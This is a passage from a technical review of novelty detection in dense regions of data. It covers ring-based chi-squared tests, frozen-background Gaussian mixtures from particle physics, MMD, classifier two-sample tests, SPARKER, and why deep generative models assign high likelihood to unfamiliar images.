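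The same change lowers the test's false positive rate below the nominal 1%. A threshold of about 26 for the smoothed t would restore the 1% rate per test and lower the minimum share for a process in one ring from 9.7% to about 7%. The threshold for the moving average should therefore be set from healthy data rather than a chi-squared table.

A longer window can detect a novel process that supplies a smaller share of the readings, but it reacts more slowly because most of the window still consists of older readings when the process starts. The table below assumes 20 rings, the usual critical value of 34.8, and smoothing over twice the window length. The delay listed is for a strong process that supplies half of the component's new readings, all in one ring.

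| Window length | Minimum share, process in one ring | Minimum share, narrow process at 0 | Readings before smoothed t reaches 34.8, strong process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7% | 36% | 61 |
| 400 | 4.8% | 18% | 150 |
| 1,600 | 2.4% | 9.0% | 390 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 1,300 |

A window 100 times as long can detect a share about a tenth as large, but takes about 20 times as long to detect the strong process. Smoothing causes much of the delay. With a window of 100, the average unsmoothed t would cross the critical value after 19 readings instead of 61. The delay is much longer for a process that is only just detectable, because the window and then the moving average must fill with affected values, which takes up to 300 readings at the default settings. Running several windows of different lengths at once would make detection both fast and sensitive, but would require more tests and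 so a stricter threshold for each.

The training data limit the length of the window too. If the detector learns its ring boundaries from m training readings, the boundaries themselves contain chance errors. On healthy data, the average t becomes approximately

18(1 + ω/m)

With 1,000 training readings and a window of 100, this is 19.8, a modest increase. With a window of 930, it reaches 34.8, and the smoothed t will fluctuate around its critical value even though nothing has changed. The 33,000-reading window that the narrow process requires at a 2% share would therefore need either several hundred thousand training readings for that one component or a threshold that allows for the uncertainty in the boundaries.

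### What happens after an alarm

The dense-region detector only reports that a novel process is present. Unlike 2SND, it doesn't add a component to the mixture. Gruhl and Sick leave procedures for reacting to a detection to future work.

This is a serious gap for a system that is meant to adapt by itself. The model still has no component for the new process, so the alarm continues for as long as that process runs and can mask the arrival of another new process in the same component. The detector also provides little to build a new component from. In the favourable case, with 9.7% of the window in one ring, about two thirds of the readings in that ring are novel. But the ring surrounds the whole centre, and its count is the same whether the excess lies in one clump or all the way round. If a process spreads over many rings, most readings in the overfull rings would not be novel.

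The alarm could trigger a refit of the mixture that keeps the old components fixed and fits an extra one to all the readings in the window. The window would then have to store the full readings as well as their distances. A hundred readings may be too few to fit a component that overlaps a known one, even when they are enough to show that something has changed.

### Gruhl's thesis

Gruhl returned to the method in his doctoral thesis, *Novelty Detection for Multivariate Data Streams with Probabilistic Models*. The thesis still treats dense and sparse regions separately, with a chi-squared detector for dense ones, and presents CANDIES as a general pattern whose parts can be exchanged. It also adds ways to handle drift and processes that stop, and describes ways to deal with noise.

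When a known process stops, the ring test can become more likely to report novelty falsely. Suppose two equally common components have centres 2 standard deviations apart, as before, and one of their processes stops. Its window keeps changing because random assignment still sends it some of the neighbour's readings. Those readings come mostly from the side facing the neighbour, and the average t rises to about 27, which is still below the critical value.

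The thesis compensates for drift with the Normal-Wishart distribution, which describes uncertainty about a Gaussian's mean and covariance together. In standard Bayesian updating, the component starts with a mean μ that carries the weight of κ earlier readings. After n new readings with average x̄, the updated mean is

(κμ + nx̄) / (κ + n)

The covariance changes in a similar way. If κ is 1,000, then 100 new readings centred at 11 would move a component's mean from 10 to 10.09. A small κ lets the component follow tool wear closely, while a large κ keeps a few odd readings from moving it much.

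Such updates can also absorb a novel process. If the narrow process at 0 supplies 2% of the readings and the model refits its Gaussian to the combined data, the fitted standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.991. This removes about a third of the excess within 0.5 of the centre, so a test based on that excess needs about twice as many readings to detect the new process. The refit has fitted part of the new process as if it were drift in the old one. This is an example of the interference that Mendelson and Lerner describe, and it is worst in dense regions, where the novel readings are close enough to the known ones to be included in the update. A detector could reduce the problem by testing new readings against an older copy of the model before updating it, although real drift would then trigger more alarms.

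Accuracy on individual readings is a poor measure of a novelty detector, because a detector that never reports anything scores well when novel readings are rare, and because the ring test can correctly report a new process without labelling any single reading as novel. A useful evaluation must measure whether the detector found each new process, how long it took, and how many false reports it made. Gruhl designed a measure for novelty detection, called the FDS, and used it to compare detectors, but the field has not settled on a standard. In 2025, *Prioritizing the Essential* described the lack of consensus as a significant challenge, proposed another evaluation framework, and noted that the measures must account for time.

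The thesis compares methods on existing datasets and synthetic streams, with separate experiments for single anomalies and novel processes. Gruhl built the generator for these streams and made it freely available along with the detectors. Generated data are particularly useful for studying dense regions because the experimenter knows the source of every reading, even when the value does not reveal it. The experimenter can place the same process at different distances from a known centre, vary its share of the readings, and measure the detection delay at each position.

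## Comparing a new sample with a reference sample

The ring test can detect a new process in a dense region, but it doesn't describe that process, and it needs a fitted component to test against. Particle physicists were working on how to describe a new process several years before CANDIES. Their method still uses Gaussians, but it recovers the new process's position, shape and share. Other tests compare the new readings directly with a reference sample, without using Gaussian components.

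### Freezing the known density

Kuusela, Malmi and colleagues (2010), in *Detection of New Physics Using Density Estimation Based Anomaly Search*, model the new sample as

(1 − ε) p(x) + ε q(x)

where p is the known density, q the novel one and ε the novel share. They first fit p to a reference sample as a Gaussian mixture, then freeze it. Fitting the new sample can now change only ε and the parameters of q, which is either one Gaussian or a small mixture. If p could change too, it would shift to cover some of the novel readings, as the refitted Gaussian did in the drift example.

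The fit uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first step puts the current guesses for ε and q into the earlier formula for P(novel | x), which gives a probability r_i that reading i is novel. The second step counts reading i as a fraction r_i of a reading from the new process. If q is a single Gaussian and the sample has n readings, the updates are

ε = (1/n) Σ r_i

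μ = Σ r_i x_i / Σ r_i

covariance = Σ r_i (x_i − μ)(x_i − μ)ᵀ / Σ r_i

Each round raises the sample's probability under the model until it reaches a local maximum. This may not be the highest maximum, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

In the running example, with the narrow process at 0 and the correct values of ε and q, a reading at 0 counts as 0.064 of a novel reading and a reading at 1 counts as 0.0004. Over 19,500 readings, these fractions add up to about 390, the number of novel readings. The method can therefore estimate the centre and width of the new process even though no single reading is likely to have come from it.

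The Higgs boson demonstration described earlier used this method. Kuusela and colleagues reduced eight measured variables to two and chose five Gaussians for the background by cross-validation, which scores each candidate model on data left out of its fit. They started the novel density with three Gaussians, and fitting left one for the lightest Higgs mass and two for each of the others. The true share of Higgs events was 10.5%, and the estimates for the four masses were 10.0%, 12.1%, 11.8% and 12.2%.

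An extra component nearly always improves the fit a little, even when the sample contains nothing new. To measure this effect, the physicists drew 50,000 resamples from the background data, fitted the extra component to each, and recorded the improvement. They calculated the reported significances by comparing the improvement on the real sample with these chance improvements.

They also trained a neural network on labelled examples of the heaviest Higgs signal. The network matched the mixture method on that signal but would probably have missed the lightest one. The mixture method found all four signals without labelled examples.

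The fit avoids the earlier ambiguity between a 2% share and a 4% share only because it assumes that q is one or two Gaussians.

The method's main weakness is its number of parameters. A Gaussian has 5 in two dimensions, 44 in eight and more than 500,000 in a thousand. Kuusela and colleagues found that the method worked fairly well up to three dimensions with a reasonable sample size. They first reduced the data to two dimensions, which they chose from background data alone, so a signal that stands out in a discarded direction can land in the middle of the background. *Advances in Multi-Variate Analysis Methods for New Physics Searches* (2021) describes a later version that adds a penalty to the likelihood and leaves the shapes of the Gaussians unconstrained.

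### Maximum mean discrepancy

A test can avoid fitting densities by comparing pairs of readings. A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of how similar two readings are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2h²), equals 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width h. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three average similarities:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

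Here X and X′ are independent readings from the new distribution, Y and Y′ are independent readings from the reference distribution, and E is the average over all such pairs. The terms cancel if the two distributions are the same. With a Gaussian kernel, they cancel only then, so MMD can in principle detect any difference, including the one-sided process that the ring test misses.

When a novel process supplies a share ε of the new sample, MMD² equals ε² times the MMD² between the novel process alone and the known one. With h set to 0.5, the MMD² between the two processes is 0.23 when the novel process is narrow and located at 0, and 1.10 when the same process is at 5. MMD² is therefore only about five times as large in the sparse case as in the dense one. The chi-squared divergence, which measures the evidence available to the best possible test, is nearly a million times as large. MMD depends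 on how much probability has moved and how far, but it gives no extra weight to readings where the known process almost never produces any.

At a 2% share and with a very large reference sample, MMD² reaches three times its chance standard deviation after about 15,000 readings in the dense case and 3,100 in the sparse one. Its chance distribution has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so this is weaker evidence than an ordinary three-standard-deviation excess. MMD is competitive in the dense region but slow in the sparse one, where about 150 readings would include three beyond 4, which would be conclusive evidence of novelty.

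The kernel width h also matters, because a wide kernel blurs a narrow excess, while few pairs of readings count as similar under a narrow one. In *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) combine several widths in their MMD baseline. They also approximate MMD with a small set of landmark points, because the exact calculation compares every pair of readings.

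### Turning the comparison into classification

A classifier two-sample test learns where the two samples differ. It labels every reference reading 0 and every new reading 1, trains a classifier on some of the readings to predict the labels, and checks its performance on the rest. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance.

In the running example, the ideal classifier would label a reading "new" if it fell within 0.49 of the centre. This is almost the same range used for counting earlier, but the classifier would learn it from the data. With equal numbers of new and reference readings, its accuracy would be only 50.5%. Showing that this differs from chance by three standard deviations would take about 39,000 held-back readings from each sample, in addition to those used for training. Even for the process at 5, accuracy would be only about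 51%, because 98% of the new readings still come from the known process. Grosso and colleagues note that such tests work well when novelties are plentiful but lose power when they are rare.

The same classifier can also pick out individual readings. Blanchard and colleagues start from the ratio of the new sample's density to the reference density:

((1 − ε) p(x) + ε q(x)) / p(x) = (1 − ε) + ε q(x)/p(x)

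The right-hand side rises whenever q(x)/p(x) rises, so the two ratios rank readings in the same order. At any false positive rate, the best rule for separating the new sample from the reference sample is also the best for separating novel readings from known ones. This result doesn't require knowing q or ε, only that ε is above zero.

The unlabelled sample makes it possible to rank points by how likely they are to be novel, which known data alone can't do. A classifier trained to distinguish the two samples learns to flag points in the middle of the known distribution if the novel distribution is narrower, and points in the tails if it is broader. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers, this detector approaches the best possible one for any novel distribution. Even the best possible detector can't reliably separate novel points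 from known ones where the two distributions overlap.

A detector is harder to learn when novel readings are rare. Suppose it stays within the false positive limit but wrongly accepts 0.1 percentage points more of the new sample than the best rule would. Those extra errors could all be novel readings, so Blanchard and colleagues' bound divides the excess error by ε, the novel share of the new sample. If that share is 2%, the detector could miss 5 percentage points more of the novel readings than the best rule would.

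If the new sample contains no novelties (ε = 0), it comes from the same distribution as the reference sample, and the classifier learns nothing useful. Blanchard and colleagues suggest mixing a few artificial readings, spread evenly over the space, into the new sample. With no real novelties present, the classifier then learns to separate known readings from artificial ones, which reproduces the low-density rule. Any real novelties should outnumber the artificial readings and determine what the classifier learns. Adding more artificial readings helps when there are no novelties but interferes with detection when there are, so the number is a compromise.

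### What the comparison reveals about the share

Because the share is ambiguous, Blanchard and colleagues estimate the smallest share that could explain the difference between the samples. This equals the true share if the novel distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the known one. The narrow process at 0 meets that condition because its density is negligible relative to the known density far from the centre.

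A detector may underestimate the share of readings that come from a broad novel process, however much data it collects. If the process is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3, its density is everywhere at least a third of the known density. A third of its readings could therefore pass for known ones, so a true share of 2% would look like 1.3%.

Any classifier gives a lower bound on the share:

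ε ≥ 1 − (fraction of the new sample labelled known) / (fraction of the reference sample labelled known)

For the narrow process, a rule that labels everything within 0.5 of the centre as new gives a bound of 1.7%, as the earlier counting argument did. Widening the range to 1 raises the bound to 1.99%, because nearly all the novel readings now fall inside it. But it also leaves fewer readings outside, so chance errors in the ratio grow. Blanchard and colleagues search over classifiers while allowing for these errors, and prove that the resulting bound holds with a chosen confidence for any distributions. If the bound is above zero, the new sample contains something the reference distribution doesn't explain.

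They also prove that the estimate converges to the smallest possible share as both samples grow, but that no rate of convergence can be guaranteed without further assumptions. No useful upper bound holds for all continuous distributions either, because a novel process can resemble the known one arbitrarily closely. A monitoring system can therefore report that at least 1% of readings are new, but it can't use the same reasoning to certify that fewer than 3% are.

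### SPARKER

In November 2025, Grosso and colleagues published SPARKER, a method designed to detect rare novelties in dense regions, and they have since revised it. Like the classifier test, it learns where the new sample differs from the reference, but it restricts the learned function f(x) to a few Gaussian bumps. This function estimates the logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the reference density. In the running example, the correct value of f(0) is only 0.046 when the narrow process is at 0, while the correct value of f(5) is 9.8 when the process is at 5.

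SPARKER builds f from M kernels, with five as the default:

f(x) = Σ a_i k_i(x) × [k_i(x) / Σ k_j(x)]

Each k_i is a Gaussian kernel with a movable centre, and its amplitude a_i can be positive for an excess or negative for a deficit. The fraction in brackets is kernel i's share of the total response at x. This fraction causes the kernel with the strongest response in a region to push away other kernels of the same sign, so they spread out instead of gathering at the largest excess.

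Training adjusts the centres and amplitudes to minimise

L = w Σ_ref (e^f(x) − 1) − Σ_new f(x)

where w corrects for the different sizes of the two samples. Raising f near new readings lowers L, and raising it near reference readings increases L. With unlimited data and a flexible enough f, the two effects balance when e^f(x) equals the density ratio. A kernel with a positive amplitude that dominates its neighbourhood moves towards nearby new readings and away from nearby reference readings. Where the two samples match, the best value of f is zero, so the kernels have no reason to stay there.

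The kernels' width starts at twice the 99th percentile of the distances between readings and shrinks steadily during training to half the 1st percentile. Starting wide lets a kernel respond to a distant excess, from which a narrow kernel would get almost no signal. Narrowing then lets the same kernel isolate the excess, which a wide kernel can't do.

The test statistic is −2L. SPARKER calculates it at several widths during training and combines the results into one statistic. To measure how large this statistic gets by chance, Grosso and colleagues repeat the whole procedure on 300 novelty-free resamples. For a 5% false positive rate, the statistic must exceed all but about 15 of the 300 values. This calibration makes no assumption about the shape of the chance distribution, but it requires 300 extra training runs and can't produce a p-value below 1/301, or about 0.3%. Establishing a three-standard-deviation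 result would require more than twice as many resamples.

Several experiments support the design. When the novelty was in the extreme tail of a one-dimensional distribution, removing the competition reduced the power from 86% to 72%, and replacing L with the usual loss for training classifiers reduced it to 68%. Using more kernels can also reduce power, because they fit more chance fluctuations in the novelty-free resamples, which raises the threshold. For one simulated particle signal with five measured variables, power fell from 70% with 2 kernels to 21% with 50.

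### The cost of density in SPARKER's tests

In one set of experiments, Grosso and colleagues came close to directly measuring the difference between dense and sparse regions. The known data are about 2,000 events from an exponential distribution, and the novel process is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.16. They placed the Gaussian at three positions and adjusted the number of novel events to keep the difficulty roughly constant. The percentages are power at a 5% false positive rate.

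| | Bulk | Tail | Extreme tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel events added | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Known events expected within two novel standard deviations of the novel centre | 263 | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| Average nearest-neighbour distance | 9% | 55% | 82% |
| MMD, 200 landmark points | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| SPARKER, five kernels | 92% | 80% | 86% |

SPARKER needed 18 times as many events from the novel process in the bulk as in the extreme tail to reach similar power. Nearest-neighbour distance worked only outside the bulk. MMD did best in the bulk and was close to chance elsewhere, as the calculation above suggests it should be when the share of novel events is so small.

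The gap was wider in two dimensions. SPARKER had 50% power to detect a cluster of about 4 novel events among 4,000 when the cluster lay in the empty space between four known clusters. Its power fell to 27% for about 40 novel events on top of a known cluster, where even the best test in the comparison reached only 30%. SPARKER is a reasonable choice when nobody knows where a novelty will appear, although novelties in dense regions remain hard to detect with it.

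Its results on images and text are more striking. In one experiment, the reference sample was 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, each described by the 1,000 outputs of an image classifier. When about ten of the 1,000 images in a new sample showed striped textures, SPARKER detected the novelty in 46% of trials at a 5% false positive rate, while baselines aimed at outliers detected it in fewer than 20%. There were 100 trials, so the 46% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points.

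In another experiment, samples of 1,000 lines mixed lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* with lines written by the language model Llama 3. SPARKER had nearly full power when 5% of the lines were machine-written, at least five times the power of the baselines. Its most active kernels showed that many of the machine-written lines could be recognized by their opening, "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), which never occurs in the poem. Grosso and colleagues had removed exact duplicates but had also restricted the language model to its most probable words, which encourages repetition. Repeated phrases form tight clusters, which are the kind of novelty a few local kernels detect best, so more varied imitations might be much harder to detect.

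### Labelling readings after detection

Once SPARKER has detected a difference, f(x) can rank individual readings. Grosso and colleagues convert it to a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 means the estimated density of the new sample is 19 times that of the reference. At this threshold, the method flagged 92.5% of the striped images in the striped-texture experiment and 1.1% of the others. Some of the false positives were ImageNet photographs that contained stripes.

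This is consistent with the limits on single observations, because a thousand features can give a large likelihood ratio even in a dense region, as ten sensors did earlier. The share of striped images still matters. If 10 of 1,000 images were striped, those rates would give about 9 correct detections and 11 false ones.

Scoring the same readings that trained the kernels can also make labelling look better than it is. Grosso and colleagues avoided this in their synthetic tests by training on half the data and labelling the other half, then swapping the halves. In the one-dimensional bulk case, SPARKER found 22% of the novel events at a 5% false positive rate for individual events. The outlier detectors found none, and a detector that knew both distributions would have found about 57%.

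### What a positive test leaves undecided

All these tests check whether two samples come from the same distribution. The distributions may differ because a novel process has started, a known process has drifted, the proportions of known processes have changed, or the reference sample is faulty. In the two-dimensional experiments, Grosso and colleagues also reduced the standard deviation of one known cluster from 2 to 1.8. This change is drift with no new process, yet SPARKER gave a positive result in 37% of trials and MMD in 91%.

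The ratio of the new density to the reference density helps distinguish these explanations. If the known processes are unchanged and a novel process makes up a share ε of the new sample, the ratio can't fall below 1 − ε anywhere. A 2% share can lower the density in any region by at most 2%, so a larger drop means that something else has changed.

| Cause | Typical pattern in the density ratio | Follow-up check |
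|---|---|---|
| Novel process | A local excess, with a small and nearly even loss elsewhere | Whether the excess keeps the same centre in later batches |
| Drift | A gain on one side of a known component and a loss on the other, or a change in its width | Whether moving or reshaping that component removes the difference |
| Changed proportions | A nearly constant gain or loss across each well-separated component | Whether changing only the weights removes the difference |
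| Faulty reference | Any of these | Whether a fresh reference sample gives the same result |

A change in the proportions of known components can easily cause a false report of novelty. Suppose a machine makes two kinds of part in equal numbers, and their readings don't overlap. If production shifts to 52% and 48%, a whole-sample test can detect the change after about 5,600 readings, far fewer than it would need to detect the narrow process at a 2% share. The fixed-background mixture would fit a new component to the extra parts, because its weights are frozen as well as its shapes. Allowing the weights of the known components to vary prevents this. The ring test is less vulnerable because it is applied to each component separately.

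Drift tends to cause a large proportional drop in readings somewhere in the distribution. If a known process with standard deviation 1 moves from a mean of 0 to 0.1, only about 4% of its probability has to move, but the fraction of readings below −2 falls from 2.28% to 1.79%, a drop of 21%. A novel process could cause the same drop by dilution only if it supplied at least 21% of all readings. That share is implausibly large for such a slight change in the distribution, so drift is the better explanation. The drop below −2 would reach three standard deviations of sampling noise after about 8,400 readings.

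This is a judgement of plausibility rather than a proof, because Blanchard and colleagues show that any difference between two distributions can be written as the known distribution plus a novel one, if the novel share is allowed to be large enough. The check also requires a method that can represent losses. SPARKER does this with negative amplitudes, but the fixed-background mixture can represent only excesses. Kuusela and colleagues also tried fitting a separate density to the new sample and comparing it with the reference density. This can show losses, but with Gaussian mixtures it classified events slightly less well.

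A faulty reference is the hardest cause to recognise from the data, because the test treats the reference as correct. In one of SPARKER's experiments, Grosso and colleagues deliberately used a faulty reference. They compared 10,000 real photographs with 100,000 reference images from CIFAR-5m, a set of artificial images generated to imitate the photographs in CIFAR-10. The test gave a p-value of at most 0.005, or about 2.6 standard deviations. The excess came from kinds of image that the generator had produced too rarely, not from anything new in the photographs.

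Kuusela and colleagues expected most anomalies in real particle data to come from detector effects or an inaccurate background model. They proposed excluding the affected region or correcting the background, then repeating the search until every anomaly had an explanation. If no adjustment to the background could explain a significant anomaly, physicists would look for a plausible new process behind it.

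## High density and high probability in deep generative models

With one or two sensors, known readings gather where their density is highest, so "dense" can mean either a high density at a point or a lot of probability in the region around it. With thousands of dimensions, a point of very high density can lie in a region that contains almost none of the known data. This matters for deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of images or other complex data, because they often assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Novelty is hard to detect when it shares a region with much of the known data, and an unfamiliar image with a high density may not do so.

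### An empty centre

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where all the numbers are 0. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre. That distance has a standard deviation of 0.7, and fewer than one sample in 100 trillion lies within 50 of the centre.

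This happens because probability is density times volume. Between distances of 27.7 and 55.4, the density falls by a factor of 10⁵⁰⁰, but the volume of a thin shell grows by a factor of 10⁹²⁴, so the outer shell is far more probable. Beyond 55.4, the density falls faster than the volume grows, so nearly all the probability lies in a narrow shell around that distance.

An input at the centre has about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density of a typical sample, so the low-density rule would never flag it. Yet it is 78 standard deviations closer to the centre than samples usually are, and anyone who checks its distance will catch it at once. Measured by probability, the centre is in a sparse region, and one observation is enough. The narrow process on ten sensors stood out earlier for the same reason. (Gruhl and Sick's boundary gets this case wrong. At 95% it is a ball of radius 56.6, so it counts the empty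 centre as dense.)

### The 2018 result

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small version of GLOW on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then gave it house numbers from the Street View House Numbers collection (SVHN). GLOW is a normalizing flow, an invertible function f that turns each image x into a code of the same size. Training makes the codes resemble samples from a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an image is then

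log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term measures how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of dimensions. Lower values mean higher densities.

The model scored test photographs of the kind it was trained on at 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers at 2.39. This gap of just over one bit applies to each of 3,072 dimensions, so on a logarithmic average the house numbers were about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as dense. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, likewise scored handwritten digits from MNIST at 1.83 and clothes at 2.96. But a model trained on house numbers gave the photographs lower densities, as expected.

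Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. Averaging five separately trained flows barely changed the result. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because the images of house numbers scored better throughout training. Images of a single colour scored best, at 0.589.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the reversal by expanding log p to second order around the mean pixel values, which are similar in the two collections. The average log density of the novel images minus that of the training images is then roughly

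½ Tr{C (Σ_q − Σ_p)}

Here C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariances of the novel and training images, and Tr sums the diagonal entries. Near a peak the log density curves downwards, so C is negative, and images that vary less get a higher average density. House numbers vary less than the photographs, with variances summed over all pixels of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1.

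For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, the formula predicts a higher density for house numbers whatever the model's parameters are, and flows of this kind did show the reversal. The expansion is crude, as its creators admit, but it also correctly predicted that fading images towards mid-grey would raise their density. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

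That describes the narrow process at 0 in the running example. The formula gives ½ × (−1) × (0.09 − 1) = 0.455, which matches the gap between the average log densities calculated earlier. With 3,072 independent sensors of this kind, the gap grows to about 1,400, while a known sample's log density varies by only about 39. The low-density rule's AUROC therefore falls from 0.19 to almost 0. A rule that also flags unusually high densities would detect every novel input.

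This argument does not require a neural network. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. Its density separated the photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.02, compared with 0.16 for a deep model.

### The typicality test

If samples come from a shell and not from the peak, a detector should check whether an input lies in the shell. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test. It relies on the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over samples from the model. The typical set consists of sequences of samples whose own average is close to H. For a batch of M inputs, the test statistic is

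T = |(1/M) Σ (−log p(x_m)) − H|

and a large T means that the batch is novel. For a single input to the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, this simplifies to half the difference between 3,072 and the input's squared distance from the centre. The centre has a T of 1,536, while known samples typically deviate by about 39.

Nobody can calculate H exactly for a deep model, so the researchers estimated it by averaging over the training images. To set the threshold, they drew many batches of M known images that were held out of training and chose a value that 99% of the batches scored below.

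The table gives the percentage of batches the test flagged when all their images were novel. The test flagged at most 5% of known batches in these cases.

| Model and training images | Novel images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOW, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| GLOW, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| GLOW, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| GLOW, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
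| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Batch size matters because real images vary in density far more than samples from a Gaussian do, so the values for known and novel images overlap. Averaging over M images shrinks the variation by a factor of √M and leaves the difference in means unchanged. The means barely differ in the last row, where PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, assigned letters nearly the same densities as clothes. A GLOW model trained on celebrity faces did even worse. CIFAR images produced a smaller T than new faces did, so any threshold that flagged them would have flagged the faces first.

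Assuming that a batch contains only novel images also favours the test. In the one-dimensional running example, if every reading comes from the narrow process at 0, 22 readings are enough to produce a difference of three standard deviations. If only 2% of readings come from that process, the test needs about 54,000, nearly three times as many as simple counting near the centre requires.

Grosso and colleagues point out that the test monitors only the batch's average log density, so it has no power against changes that leave this average the same. Its power also falls when the model's entropy estimate is poor. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves show that the test can fail if the novel source's typical set lies inside the known one, which is the dense case again, here defined by probability.

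Wang and colleagues found that flagging single images with either unusually high or unusually low density helped with some novel data and hurt with others. For the deep model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it on celebrity faces from 0.88 to 0.77. They also describe inputs this method can never catch. Suppose the known data are 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers, and a novel input consists of one pair of numbers, whose squares add up to 2, repeated 1,536 times. The squares average exactly 1, so the input lies on the shell, but the repetition is obvious. Their own test looks for such correlations in what a model of the known images leaves unexplained. Even with a linear model, it separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95.

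They also caution that the proof that samples concentrate in a thin typical set covers only special families of distributions, such as those with independent components. Natural images don't clearly belong to any of these families.

### True densities and model errors

According to the typicality explanation, house numbers may have a high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs but lie in a region so small that samples never come from it. As evidence, its proponents note that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling a house number.

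Zhang and colleagues think this gets the true distribution wrong. Nobody would expect to find a house number among photographs of animals and vehicles, even in an infinite sample, so its true density should be zero. The high density the model assigns it must then be an estimation error. They concede that the assumption of zero density cannot be tested.

Their strongest point is that a very small error can make a model assign higher likelihoods to novel images than to known ones. Suppose the known source produces a million different images with equal probability, and a model wrongly moves 0.01% of its probability onto 100 novel images from another source. Each of those 100 now has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any known image. The model is still excellent by the usual measures, since its average log-likelihood on known images drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8156 and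 only one in 10,000 of the images it generates is wrong.

Experiments also support this. Kirichenko and others trained a flow to lower its density on particular novel images. Zhang and colleagues later did the same with PixelCNN++, and the known images kept their high likelihoods. Models that fit the known data about equally well can therefore assign very different likelihoods to the novel images. Ordinary training seems not to find the models that avoid the reversal.

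They also call the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any one sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. The all-heads sequence is outside the typical set because nearly all sequences that occur have about 75 heads. But we could replace one sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, so size and probability alone give no reason to call 100 heads novel.

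That is correct, but people also distrust 100 heads because a faulty coin or a lazy record-keeper would produce it easily, whereas no comparable source favours one particular mixture of 75 heads and 25 tails. The known coin produces 100 heads about three times in ten trillion. Even if the prior odds of a coin stuck on heads were one in a million, seeing 100 heads would raise them to about three million to one. The likelihood ratio explains why typicality works when a plausible novel source concentrates outside the shell.

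Zhang and colleagues also object that any overlap between the two kinds of image would rule out perfect detection. This objection seems weak, because the unavoidable error can be too small to matter, as it was for the process at 5.

They don't reject the typicality score. If a model is known to give some novel images densities that are too high, flagging unusually high densities is a sensible correction whatever the true distribution looks like, so both sides can recommend the same test.

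### Why simpler images score higher

Neither position explains why the reversal runs from complicated images to simple ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use a standard identity. If q is the novel distribution and p is the model, the average log density of the novel data is

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how badly the model fits the novel data, and H(q) is that data's entropy. A poor fit lowers the average, but a low entropy raises it. In the running example, the mismatch between the narrow process at 0 and the known process lowers the average by 0.75, while the narrow process's lower entropy raises it by 1.20. The novel readings therefore score higher even though the model is perfect.

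House numbers and digits look simpler than photographs and clothes, and constant images are simpler still, which fits the observed direction. However, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They also concede that model error may be part of the explanation. If the two kinds of image never overlapped and the model were perfect, KL(q‖p) would be infinite and the novel images would have a density of zero, but real models don't behave that way.

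In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and generic ways of turning images into codes, neither of which is specific to the training set. In a smooth picture, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so a flow can give the picture a high density whatever it shows. They improved detection by changing the flow's layers to favour the content of the images. The features that help a flow generate sharp images can therefore make it worse at detecting novelty.

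Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can give simple images high density but little probability. Images lie near sets with fewer dimensions than the full 3,072-dimensional space, and simple images lie near the sets with the fewest. In a three-dimensional version, known data might form a thin sheet and novel data a thin thread some distance away. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 along their length, the sheet also has a standard deviation of 1 across its width, and the standard deviation in every remaining direction is 0.0001. Even if the model gives the thread only a thousandth of its probability, the density at the thread's centre is still ten times that at the sheet's centre, because the thread occupies far less volume.

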